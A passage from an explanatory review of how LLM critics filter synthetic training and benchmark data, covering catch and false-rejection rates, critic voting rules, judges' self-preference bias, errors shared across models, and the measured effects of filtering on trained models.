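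Combining the students' rejections with the human audit gives a rough estimate that 13% to 19% of the examples GPT-4.1-nano approved were flawed, assuming the rejections were right and the auditor's rates are accurate. The students would have caught only about half to two thirds of those, so a single human review is also an imperfect filter.

GLM-5-Turbo flagged more flaws than the human auditor on all nine criteria behind the table. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was oversensitive and that the human rates are more reliable. They may be right, since critic models often flag faults that don't exist, as Jin and Chen found with code. But the pattern would be the same if the human had overlooked flaws. A second person could help settle this by reading the examples on which the model and the human disagreed. The audit covered only accepted examples, so it doesn't measure how many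 sound ones GPT-4.1-nano discarded.

### A strict filter based on human findings

Bai and colleagues used human checks to design a filter as well as to test one. Their *InFi-Check* data consists of documents paired with claims, some of which contain deliberate errors. Before adding any errors, they had three models vote on whether the document supported each sentence of a claim. If a sentence failed, one of the models rewrote it and the three voted again, until it passed.

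Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then read 100 of the finished training examples and found problems in 22. In 11 of these, a sentence marked as supported contained a hallucination that the vote was meant to catch but that remained after repeated voting and rewriting. Another six cited incomplete evidence, three marked a correct sentence as wrong, and two gave the wrong type of error or a faulty explanation.

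Bai and colleagues wrote a stricter filter for their benchmark based on these findings. It used a separate GPT-4.1 prompt to check for each kind of problem and kept an example only if it passed every check. They report that this filter identified all the errors the annotators had found. However, they had written its prompts with those errors in mind, so the result probably overstates how well it would do on new ones. Their list of the errors it identified also omits incomplete evidence, so the result may cover only 16 of the 22 examples.

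A second check gives better evidence of what the strict filter missed. Three annotators read 140 of the examples it had kept, 20 for each of six error types and 20 labelled as having no error. They found two problems, both in claims labelled as error-free. That is 1.4% of the sample, but error-free claims make up almost half of the benchmark and only a seventh of the sample, so the adjusted estimate of flawed examples is about 5%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 20 error-free claims, but those claims most closely match a training filter's task, which is to approve only sound answers.

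Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the strict filter may discard correct examples. The unfiltered training set has about 12.4 examples per source document, and the filtered benchmark has about 2.7. If filtering caused the whole difference, it removed more than three quarters of the examples. Since annotators had found problems in only 22% of the similar training data, most of the removed examples would then have been sound. But the researchers may also have generated fewer examples per document for the benchmark, in which case filtering removed a smaller share.

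### Test questions rated ten out of ten

The filter in *DKL* cleaned test questions about two technical manuals, not training data. It kept only the question-answer pairs that Llama 3.1 70B rated 10 out of 10, which reduced one set from 425 pairs to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554.

Three experts labelled 50 pairs from each manual, and a fourth decided when all three disagreed. They judged 24 of the 100 pairs ill-formed, so the filter's 71% catch rate means it caught 17 of them. The true rate could be from about 51% to 85%.

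The experts' sample came from the unfiltered sets, so it included pairs that the filter kept and pairs that it removed. The paper could therefore have reported how many of the 76 well-formed pairs the filter rejected, but it gives only the share of ill-formed pairs that the filter caught. The table's estimates of the missing figures assume that this share was 71% in both sets.

| | First manual | Second manual |
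|---|---|---|
| Ill-formed, according to the experts | 18% | 30% |
| Removed by the filter | 26% | 32% |
| Estimated false rejection rate | 17% | 15% |
| Estimated sound share of the removed pairs | 52% | 33% |
| Estimated ill-formed share of the kept pairs | 7% | 13% |

These figures are rough because each column is based on 50 labelled pairs. They suggest that a threshold of 10 out of 10 discards a moderate share of sound examples and still keeps a noticeable share of flawed ones.

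The 71% also doesn't measure how many hallucinations the filter catches. The experts called a pair ill-formed if the question or answer was vague, incomplete or hard to understand without its original context. In one pair that the filter removed, the question is about a program's memory and processor use, and the answer lists both as "not specified". Detecting this takes no knowledge of the subject. The critic's input was only the question and answer, so it couldn't have checked a believable but false technical detail against the manual.

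### Discarding a claim after one objection

*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of claims about databases, used three critics and let any one of them discard a claim. GPT-5 wrote the claims from questions with known answers. Each claim is labelled by whether the database supports it, contradicts it or lacks the information to decide. The critics were Phi-4, Grok 3 mini and Mistral Small, chosen from companies other than GPT-5's developer to avoid self-preference.

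Each critic received the original question and answer, and judged whether the label was correct and whether the claim made sense on its own. For claims that the database couldn't settle, critics answered two more questions. The filter discarded a claim if any critic objected on any question, and critics were prompted to answer "no" when unsure. It removed about 14% of the claims and left 53,368.

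Theologitis and colleagues labelled 300 claims themselves, using half to adjust the prompts and half to test them. The test half contained four problematic claims, and the panel of critics rejected all four. This is weak evidence of a high catch rate, because a panel that catches half of problematic claims would catch all four about 6% of the time. The researchers don't report how many of the other 146 claims the panel rejected.

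Their figures nevertheless suggest that most of the discarded claims were sound. If the rate of four problematic claims in 150 (2.7%) holds for the whole dataset, the filter discarded about 7,000 sound claims to remove at most 1,700 flawed ones. Even if the true rate were 6.7%, the top of the 95% confidence interval, about half of the discarded claims would be sound.

The critics also flagged 5.6% of all claims as having the wrong label (supported, contradicted or undecidable), but the researchers found no wrong labels in the 150 claims they checked. If 5.6% of labels were wrong, a random sample of that size would contain about eight of them. Unless the researchers overlooked several, most of these objections were false alarms.

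Theologitis and colleagues chose this outcome because they wanted to catch as many flawed claims as possible, even if that meant losing borderline ones. GPT-5 can easily write more claims, but an incorrect label in a public benchmark affects the score of every model tested on it.

### Raising a flag only when every run agrees

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 critics that check the output of products from MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each critic checks for one type of failure, such as false claims or excessive praise. The critics don't filter training data. Their flags go to human analysts, who decide whether a product needs changing, and MagicSchool needed fewer of those flags to be false alarms.

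Most flags had been wasting the analysts' time. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations and did not confirm 94% of them. Once, a supplier upgraded a judge model, and the pass rate for factual accuracy dropped from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate to establish that the judge had changed and the answers had not become worse.

Rohlfs and colleagues then made 16 of the 21 critics judge each output several times, with the same model and prompt. These critics flag an output only if all three, four or five runs fail it. They stop at the first run that passes it, so most sound outputs need little more than one run. The other five critics, including the one for factual accuracy, still judge each output once.

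The team compared the old and new critics on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The old critics raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6% precision). The new critics raised 88, of which 43 were correct (49%). The paper notes that the study did not validate its results against human labels, so people may not have checked every flag.

The voting rule can't explain the whole improvement, because requiring more runs to agree can only remove flags, and the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Rohlfs and colleagues had also switched some judge models and rewritten most of the prompts. For example, they told some critics to pass anything that was a judgment call. In 11 prompts, they replaced checklists, where any single item could fail an output, with an overall assessment of the output. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for cut-off or malformed output, which is easier to recognise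 than an invented fact.

The critic for incomplete answers raised a flag only after five failures in a row, yet all 20 of its flags were false. Requiring every run to fail works best against random false alarms, which often don't recur in a second run.

The team wrote 570 cases of obvious failure to check that the new critics still caught serious problems, and the critics flagged all of them. People had reviewed these cases and dropped the borderline ones, so the result shows little about how often the critics miss ordinary failures. Measuring that rate would require reading outputs that no critic flagged.

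### How rarity and the voting rule distribute errors

For k critics that err independently, each with catch rate r and false rejection rate f, the two rules give:

| Rule | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reject after any objection | 1 − (1 − r)^k | 1 − (1 − f)^k |
| Reject only if all object | r^k | f^k |

The next table applies these formulas to 10,000 examples, with r = 80% and f = 5%. It compares a generator that makes many errors with one that makes few.

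| Flawed examples | Rule | Flawed, rejected | Flawed, kept | Sound, rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | One critic | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 80% |
| 2,000 | Any of three objects | 1,984 | 16 | 1,141 | 63% |
| 2,000 | All three object | 1,024 | 976 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 50 | One critic | 40 | 10 | 498 | 7% |
| 50 | Any of three objects | 50 | 0 | 1,419 | 3% |
| 50 | All three object | 26 | 24 | 1 | 95% |

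When flaws are common, rejecting an example if any critic objects can be worth the loss of sound examples, since here it removes nearly 400 more flawed examples than a single critic does. When flaws are rare, the same rule removes only ten more flawed examples and discards more than 900 additional sound ones. Real critics' errors overlap, so in practice either rule would give results closer to a single critic's.

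Failures were extremely rare in MagicSchool's test. The 21 critics made about 52,000 judgments on the 2,482 cases, and fewer than one in a thousand of those judgments correctly flagged a failure. If failures are that rare, a critic that caught every one and wrongly flagged only 1% of sound outputs would have a precision of about 8%. In ClaimDB, where 2.7% of claims were problematic, the same critic would have a precision of 73%. The two projects' precision figures therefore can't show which had better critics.

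The choice of rule also depends on whom each kind of error affects. Under ClaimDB's rule, the developer has to generate more claims and loses some variety if the critics flag unusual claims more often, but users of the benchmark are better protected from bad items. Under MagicSchool's rule, analysts get a list short enough to read, but teachers and students may encounter failures that the critics didn't flag. MagicSchool can tolerate some misses because it has other safeguards, including real-time moderation. The critics also have further chances to flag a failure that recurs, and one flag may be enough to prompt a repair.

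A training filter is closer to ClaimDB in this respect. A flawed example that passes goes into the training data, and people may never look at it again, while a rejected example is usually easy to replace. Even so, rejecting an example after any objection makes sense only if flaws are common or harmful enough to justify losing sound examples.

The best way to combine critics' votes also depends on whether they tend to approve or flag too much. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre for educational technology at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that approved nearly everything and caught less than a quarter of invalid outputs. A majority vote helped only slightly, since most judges approved the invalid outputs too. Treating an output as suspect when even a few judges objected worked much better. Requiring every judge to object would have made the filter even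 more lenient, whereas MagicSchool's judges had been flagging too much.

A developer can handle split votes separately from approvals and rejections. MagicSchool records outputs on which the runs disagree but keeps them out of the analysts' main list. A training filter could similarly keep the examples that all critics approve, discard those that all reject, and send the rest to a stronger critic or a person. The developer could also read a sample from each of the three groups to estimate the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

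## Experiments in which a model judges its own work

To guard against self-preference, Theologitis and colleagues chose ClaimDB's critics from companies other than the generator's developer. How well this works depends on why a model misses errors in its own work.

A model may miss an error in its own work because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it. If a generator learned that the Harrow Street baths opened in 1918, when the correct date is 1908, it will approve "1918" in its own answer and in any other model's. Checking the answer against a source passage would expose the error, as would using a critic that learned the correct date.

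Alternatively, the model may have learned the right date and would reject "1918" in another model's answer, but it accepts the error in its own. Only this case is self-preference in the strict sense. A developer might reduce it by disguising the text's source or by using a different critic.

Comparing catch rates usually can't separate these two causes. In tests by Kamoi and colleagues, GPT-4 caught a much smaller share of its own errors than of Llama 2's, but the two models had made different errors, and GPT-4 presumably made many of its own because it lacked the relevant knowledge. A cleaner experiment keeps the error identical and changes only its apparent author. It also helps to have a second critic judge the same errors. If it misses them as often as the first, they are probably just hard to detect.

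### The same error under two labels

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran the cleaner experiment on 14 open models that were not trained for long reasoning. Each item was a question with a wrong answer or a faulty solution. In one condition, the error stood in the user's message, and the model replied to it. In the other, the same text stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The items ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics problems. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right final answer, and defined the blind spot as:

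blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own reply / success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could correct the same errors when they were presented as the user's. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

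Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets he examined, the median example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

This doesn't show that models are biased toward their own work, because they hadn't written the planted errors. Tsui claims only that the text's position in the conversation matters. The blind spot can therefore affect a pipeline that asks a generator to check its answer before ending its reply. A filter that puts the stored example into a new prompt already presents it as user input, even if the generator and critic are the same model.

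A new prompt solves only part of the problem. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and not used it. A critic explicitly told to look for errors might catch more. Still, presenting errors in the user's message led models to catch far fewer natural errors than planted ones, which suggests that missing knowledge is the bigger obstacle in practice.

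### Criteria that a program can check

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured self-preference on tasks where a program can determine the right verdict. Twelve models wrote outputs for two benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, then judged their own outputs and one another's. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and the models judged whether each program satisfied each of 5,685 tests.

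A judge that passes many of its own failures may simply be lenient with everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore use a ratio:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A failure is a criterion that the output does not meet. Unrelated models are those outside the judge's model family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models. The table gives results for five judges on LiveCodeBench.

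| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Accuracy on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 79% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy and the worst ratio. Its own programs failed only 337 tests, which accounted for about 0.5% of its verdicts. It wrongly passed 128 of these, which lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. But a developer who uses GPT-5 as both generator and critic depends entirely on how it judges those 337 failures. If each test were a training example, about 5.9% of GPT-5's examples would be flawed before filtering and about 2.4% afterwards. If GPT-5 caught its own failures as often as it catches those of unrelated models,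 only about 0.1% would be flawed afterwards.

On IFEval the evidence is much weaker. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, which includes 1 (no bias). GPT-5 had only 32 failures and, as a judge, passed 7 of them. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant.

A judge with a ratio near 1 can still be a poor critic. Gemma 3 4B had a ratio of 1.03 on IFEval because it accepted 99% of its own failures and 96% of other models' failures. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick had a far lower ratio than GPT-5 but accepted twice as large a share of its own failures. Qwen 3 235B accepted few failures of any kind, but its 65% accuracy implies that it also rejected nearly half of the tests that programs had passed.

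### Why GPT-5 passed its own failures

GPT-5's ratio is high partly because the unrelated models include weak ones, whose programs often fail in obvious ways. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the only comparison, the ratio falls from 20 to 6.2. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at the 209 tests that both GPT-5's and Claude's programs failed, the ratio was still 5.5, with an interval from 3.1 to 12.8, so harder tests don't explain the whole effect.

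But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread it the same way when judging that program and accept the wrong output. Claude's program may fail because of a different mistake, one that GPT-5 can detect. The ratio would then be high even if GPT-5 treated every author alike. The experiment can't rule this out, because GPT-5 never judges the same error attributed to two different authors.

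Some of GPT-5's failures seem hard for other models to catch too. The published ratios imply that GPT-oss-120B passed at least 30% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 20% of its own. A developer who replaced GPT-5 as the judge with this smaller model from the same company would therefore gain little. GPT-5 passed only about 7% of GPT-oss-120B's failures and 6% of Claude's.

Some evidence also suggests that recognising its own output makes a judge more lenient. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. But a judge may be more likely to say it wrote a program that looks right to it, so recognition may not be what causes the leniency.

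Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested the effect of recognisable style more directly. They compared how often a judge preferred its own answers with how often three other models preferred them. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, while largely keeping the content. Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Familiar wording therefore seems to account for part of the bias, at least in judgments of helpfulness. Rewriting every example before filtering would be a risky remedy, though, because the rewriting model could add errors.

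### Deserved preference

A model that generates good answers should often prefer its own when it acts as judge. Suppose one model solves 90 of 100 problems, another solves 60, and their successes are independent. Only the first model is right on about 36 problems, and only the second is right on about 6. If the first model judged these 42 cases perfectly, it would choose its own answer in 36 of them, and would look heavily biased if bias were measured by how often a model chooses itself.

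In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks with known answers to distinguish when models were right to prefer their own answers from when they were wrong. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more tasks also judged more accurately, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

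However, when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5 72B preferred it in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% in factual questions. The two findings are compatible because the model rarely makes mistakes, so its preference for its own answers is mostly correct even though it usually fails to detect the wrong ones. In the example above, a model that always recognises its own right answers and prefers its wrong ones 86% of the time would choose its own answer about 41 times and be right in 36 of them.

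The 86% doesn't isolate self-preference either. It covers only problems the model got wrong, where it is most likely to lack the necessary knowledge. A model that judged answers only by whether they matched its own conclusion would choose its own answer every time, even without knowing who wrote it. The result is discouraging for filtering whatever the cause, because a filter's catch rate depends only on how it handles flawed examples.

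Chen, Wei and colleagues asked models to choose between two answers, while a filter usually judges one example at a time. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they scored outputs individually or checked them against criteria. Self-preference is therefore a greater risk for developers who build preference data from such comparisons than for those who only accept or reject examples.

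Some models disfavour their own text. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as almost equal. For each of 20 judges, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in comparable pairs by other models. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

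Claude Sonnet 4.5's low figure contrasts with its ratio of 1.8 on code tests, but the tasks differ. Yang, Hu and colleagues used everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, and measured preference between answers of similar quality rather than tolerance of errors. Their result also depends on the two scoring models. If those models overrate Claude's answers, Claude may be right to choose the others. A developer can't assume that a model's self-preference on one task applies to another.

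### Whether longer reasoning helps

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and least often when they had been trained for long reasoning. The effect was larger for mathematics and programming than for factual questions. Reasoning can help a judge notice a mistake by solving the problem again, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

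The other two studies found no such benefit. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5 32B. The ordinary version overrated its own answers by 2.6 percentage points, one reasoning version by 4.8 and another by 0.6. With 500 requests, differences this small may be noise. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reasoned on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every setting. Claude's rose from 0.98 by default to about 1.6 with low, medium or high reasoning effort, though the uncertainty around these ratios is wide.

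Much of this disagreement may come from what each study measured. With more reasoning, Claude's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, even as its ratio got worse. For example, a judge could at first pass 36% of both its own failures and other models' failures, then pass 15% and 10% with more reasoning. Its ratio would rise from 1 to 1.5, but it would catch 85% of its own failures instead of 64%. The higher ratio is a problem when ranking competing models, because it gives the judge's own model an unfair advantage. A developer filtering one generator's examples would still be better off with the judge that passes 15%, provided it doesn't reject too many sound examples.

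Yang, Hu and colleagues instead asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias of strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average. As with reasoning, the judges' smaller preference for their own text doesn't show that they found more errors in it.

### Panels and self-preference

A panel weakens self-preference because a biased judge has only one vote. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families. On LiveCodeBench, this reduced the ratio from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's outputs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet's outputs. On IFEval, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the reductions on that benchmark was statistically significant.

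GPT-5's vote alone can't account for the remaining 4.2, because one of its failures passes only if at least two of the other four judges also approve it. Pombal and colleagues found direct signs that judges share errors. On tests that every model's program had failed, "fail" was the only correct verdict, but the judges agreed more than chance would predict about which of these failures to pass.

A lower ratio would make the panel fairer, but it doesn't guarantee that the panel catches more of GPT-5's errors. Two of its members, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, each passed more than half of unrelated models' failures when judging alone. If the whole panel passed 9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 4.2 would mean it passed about 38% of GPT-5's, the same share as GPT-5 alone. Before paying for four more judges, a developer should compare the share of the generator's errors that the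 panel and the single critic each let through.

### Errors that models from different developers share

A critic from another company helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one set, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

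Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because people and models both pick some wrong options more often than others. The reason two models agree on a wrong answer doesn't matter for filtering, because the critic approves the answer either way.

In the set of 71 models, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, and an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, according to Kim and colleagues. As generators and critics improve, they will make fewer errors, but they may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

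Models with different brand names may be the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Some models also graded others, using their own answers as the key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake, and underrated more accurate models, because they marked down right answers to questions they had got wrong. In a filter, the first error lets flawed examples through, and the second removes sound examples that might have taught the trained model something the critic had not learned.

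Shared errors can also make a majority vote wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer. Weaker models also lower a majority vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

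Different types of judge can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the decision model *jev* with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the 84 errors that *jev* made most confidently across seven sets of graded texts and dialogues, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so 95% of the time. No panel of judges was reliably more accurate than its best member.

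A judge was counted as wrong when it differed from human raters, who often disagreed with each other. Of *jev*'s 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, the raters disagreed on 62. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of a vague criterion. Plain factual errors, such as a false date, leave less room for interpretation, so the overlap between judges' mistakes on them could be smaller or larger.

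### Consistent models that repeat mistakes

When a generator approves its own example, it agrees with itself, but the example may still be bad. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, June 2026) tested this kind of self-agreement in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model produced something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, then judged in a new prompt whether its output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" the correct answer, then had to solve the rewritten question. The tests need no answer key because they measure whether a model agrees with itself.

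Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared the scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' results on a medical exam. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

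The link between consistency and mistakes appears only in comparisons between models. Within a model, being more consistent about one medical concept than another did not predict which of the two it would make more mistakes on. The evidence therefore rests largely on ten models and is statistically modest (p = 0.036 when the analysis allows for this). The result also depends heavily on one test, in which a model writes an answer with an incomplete justification and then reviews it. A general tendency to say "yes" could make a model look consistent and also lead it to approve bad medical advice, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from consistency.

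A developer can't choose a critic by how often it approves its own output, because high approval may mean that the generator is good or that the critic makes the same mistakes. The study doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, and an inconsistent critic would also be undesirable because its rejections would be partly arbitrary.

### What a different critic can repair

Replacing the critic removes errors that the generator could have recognised in another model's text but passed in its own. It removes the others only where the new critic knows something that the generator doesn't. If u is the share of flawed examples that a model lacks the knowledge to reject, and e is the share of the rest that it passes because the text is its own, then:

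miss rate in self-review = u + (1 − u)e

With u = 30% and e = 20%, self-review misses 44% of the flawed examples. Suppose a different critic does not favour the text but overlooks 10% of the errors that the generator could recognise. It misses 37% of the flawed examples if it shares every gap in the generator's knowledge, and 22% if it shares only half of them. In this example, the new critic's different knowledge reduces missed errors more than its impartiality does.

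None of the experiments above measured u and e for a working filter. Tsui's results on planted errors suggest that a model can miss many errors in its own reply that it is able to correct, but a new prompt avoids most of that problem without a second model. His results on natural errors, and the mistakes that models from different developers share, suggest that u is often large. A critic from another company is still a sensible default, because it may catch some errors that the generator would miss and usually costs little extra. A critic from the generator's own family is a weaker choice, as GPT-oss-120B's verdicts on GPT-5's programs illustrate.

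A more capable critic will usually catch more errors, but in an experiment on selecting from Llama 2's text, Llama 3 did worse than Llama 2 itself. To catch errors that all available critics miss, the developer needs information from outside the models, such as the source passage, a test that runs the code, or a person who knows the subject.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers. For a filter, this means labelling a sample of the generator's own flawed examples and having the generator and each candidate critic judge it. A different critic would catch the errors that only the generator passes. If all the critics pass the same errors, adding more of them to a panel will not help.

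## What filtering does to the trained model

A critic can catch most flawed examples and still make no difference to the model trained on the rest. To measure the effect, a developer has to train three models from the same starting point, with the same settings and data from the same generator. One model gets all the generated examples, another gets only those the critic kept, and the third gets a random subset of the same size as the filtered set.

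The random subset matters because filtering shrinks the dataset as well as removing flaws, and training on less data can help or hurt by itself. Suppose the model scores 50 with all the data, 54 with the filtered data and 53 with the random subset. Three of the four points gained then came from using less data, and the developer could have gained them without the critic.

### AlpaGasus

*AlpaGasus* made all of these comparisons in 2023. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT score the accuracy of 52,002 examples in Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. Only 9,229 examples (18%) reached the threshold of 4.5 out of 5. Chen's team then trained separate LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on those examples, the full set, and 9,229 random examples.

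GPT-4 compared the models' answers to instructions from four test sets and preferred the filtered model to those trained on the full data and on a random subset. Three people also compared the 13B models trained on filtered and full data, using 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63 times, lost 33 and tied 64. They didn't judge the random-subset model, so the evidence that ChatGPT's choices beat random ones comes from GPT-4's judgments and four benchmarks, which test reasoning (BBH), reading (DROP), programming (HumanEval) and knowledge (MMLU).

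| Benchmark | 7B, random | 7B, filtered | 7B, full | 13B, random | 13B, filtered | 13B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| DROP | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| MMLU | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

Training on the filtered data beat training on the random subset in all eight comparisons, but only by about one point on average. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the margins there amount to one extra problem solved. Training on the full dataset did best on MMLU, by about two points.

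Training on fewer examples did not by itself improve the models. When Chen and colleagues used only 3,000 or 6,000 of the 9,229 selected examples, the models did worse than with the full selection. Lowering the threshold to 4 kept about 39,000 examples, and the resulting model beat the full-data model on only two of the four test sets.

ChatGPT must have rejected many sound examples. In the *Self-Instruct* audit, a researcher found 54% of similar data valid in every part. If Alpaca was about as clean, it contained about 28,000 sound examples, and the filter discarded at least two thirds of them. The trained model still improved, so losing them seems to have done little harm overall. It may have hurt programming, where the filter kept only 85 of 718 examples (12%) and the filtered model showed no advantage.

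### Reasoning problems and open-ended requests

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, filtering helped much more with reasoning problems than with open-ended requests. Yu and colleagues filtered the reasoning problems by a vote among sampled answers and the open-ended requests by reward scores, so neither result measures the effect of filtering with a critic that reads the stored example.

For reasoning, Qwen3-4B wrote 5,000 problems with answers, and the researchers trained that model's base version on them by reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks was 53.0% with all the problems and 57.2% with the 2,926 that passed the vote. When both sets had 893 problems, filtering raised accuracy from 50.9% to 54.2%, so most of the benefit remained. More than half of the gain in the larger comparison came from AMC 23, a set of only 40 competition problems.

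For open-ended requests, the average score across two benchmarks rose only from 53.9 to 54.7, again with equal amounts of training data. The score rose on AlpacaEval and fell on Arena-Hard. The filter kept only the best of 32 instructions from each prompt.

The training method may explain part of this difference. In the reasoning experiment, the model received a reward for matching the stored answer, so when that answer was wrong, training rewarded wrong solutions. The open-ended examples had no stored answer. Instead, a reward model ranked new responses, and one response can be better than another even when the instruction is unclear.

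The quality of the original data also mattered. The same reward filter raised the score for human-written requests from 46.8 to 50.7, which Yu and colleagues attribute to human data being noisier.

Improving the generator often did more than filtering its output. When Qwen3-4B wrote problems and answers without reasoning first, the trained model averaged 42.7%. Answer voting raised this to 45.1% but kept only 646 of the 5,000 problems. When the generator reasoned before answering, the trained model averaged 49.5% with no filter. When the weaker base model supplied the answers, filtering changed the average by −0.7 to +2.1 points, perhaps because a weak model's mistakes often win the vote.

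### Larger comparisons with random selection

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) repeated AlpaGasus's scoring and tested three other selection strategies on four datasets. They trained LLaMA 7B on subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, only the DEITA strategy consistently beat random subsets. Like AlpaGasus, DEITA scores quality, but it also skips examples that closely resemble ones it has already chosen.

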